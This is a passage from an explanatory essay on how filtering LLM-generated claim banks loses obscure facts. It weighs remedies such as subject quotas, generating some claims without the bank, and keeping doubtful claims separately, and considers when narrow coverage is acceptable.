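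The measure doesn't check whether claims are true, so a model can raise its score by inventing things. Some of the small models' advantage could come from errors. For a claim bank, D is meaningful only for claims that have passed an outside check.

Averages can also hide the loss of rare facts, so these need a separate test. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) uses questions such as how many goals the footballer Sun Jihai scored in the Premier League, and records correct, incorrect and unattempted answers separately. Gemini 3 Pro got 89.7% right in a single trial, and four DeepSeek models averaged between 68% and 75%. Running such questions with and without the bank would help show what kind of harm it does. More unattempted answers would suggest that the bank had made the model cautious, while more incorrect answers would suggest that it was steering the model towards better-known answers.

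### Remedies

A *quota* reserves places in the bank for each subject, for example five each for a slow-worm's anatomy, diet, reproduction and habitat. The program compares claims only with others on the same subject, so an uncertain claim about diet doesn't have to outscore "A slow-worm has no legs". The user should supply the list of subjects, because a model may leave out those it has the least information about.

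Quotas let in more errors. Suppose the model in the first table also generates 40 false obscure claims, and the filter passes 5% of them. The bank then holds eight true and two false obscure claims. Lowering the threshold for these subjects to fill a quota might pass 60% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, or 24 and 12. The quota then adds 16 true claims and ten false ones, which is worthwhile only if a false claim does less than 1.6 times as much harm as a true one does good. Setting a minimum score, and leaving places empty when no claim reaches it, would limit the errors.

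Another remedy is to generate some claims without the bank in the prompt. In the table of rounds, doing this for half the claims keeps the obscure share at 6.3%, where it would otherwise approach zero. Doing it for all of them keeps the share at only 12.9%, because the filter still removes most obscure claims. When the bank is left out, the model also loses whatever help it gives.

Evidence from chatbots suggests that this loss is often small. Huang and colleagues found that replacing a model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries usually kept the quality of later answers and sometimes improved it. Models that saw the full replies tended to rehash them. Removing the replies altogether lowered quality modestly, and also removing the user's earlier messages lowered it substantially. A program that hides the bank should therefore still show the model the user's full request.

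The program can also keep doubtful claims in a separate list, with their scores. This recovers some of the 32 obscure truths that the filter dropped in the first example. If the list stays out of the prompt, it uses only storage, and the program can rescore the claims later or offer them to the user as unconfirmed. Putting them in the prompt is riskier, because a later rewrite may leave out that they are doubtful, as the memory software in *Manufactured Confidence* did with a hedged remark.

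Quotas and doubtful lists address the narrowing caused by the filter, while bank-free generation addresses the influence of earlier text. A loop with both problems therefore needs a combination, but how well any combination works in a full loop is unknown.

### When a narrow bank is enough

Many questions can be answered from a few facts. A model can use the fact that a slow-worm is a lizard to decide whether it can shed its tail, so losing a claim about its diet makes no difference. Removing duplicates and trivial claims also shrinks a bank without making the answers worse. Narrower coverage can be acceptable where errors could cause serious harm, as in a list of drug interactions that a doctor will act on, provided the list is labeled as incomplete.

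Narrow coverage is much harder to accept in an overview, a list of possible diagnoses, or a bank of claims that will be used for many later questions. Readers of an overview usually don't know the subject well enough to notice what is missing, and someone building a shared bank can't know which obscure claim a later question will depend on.
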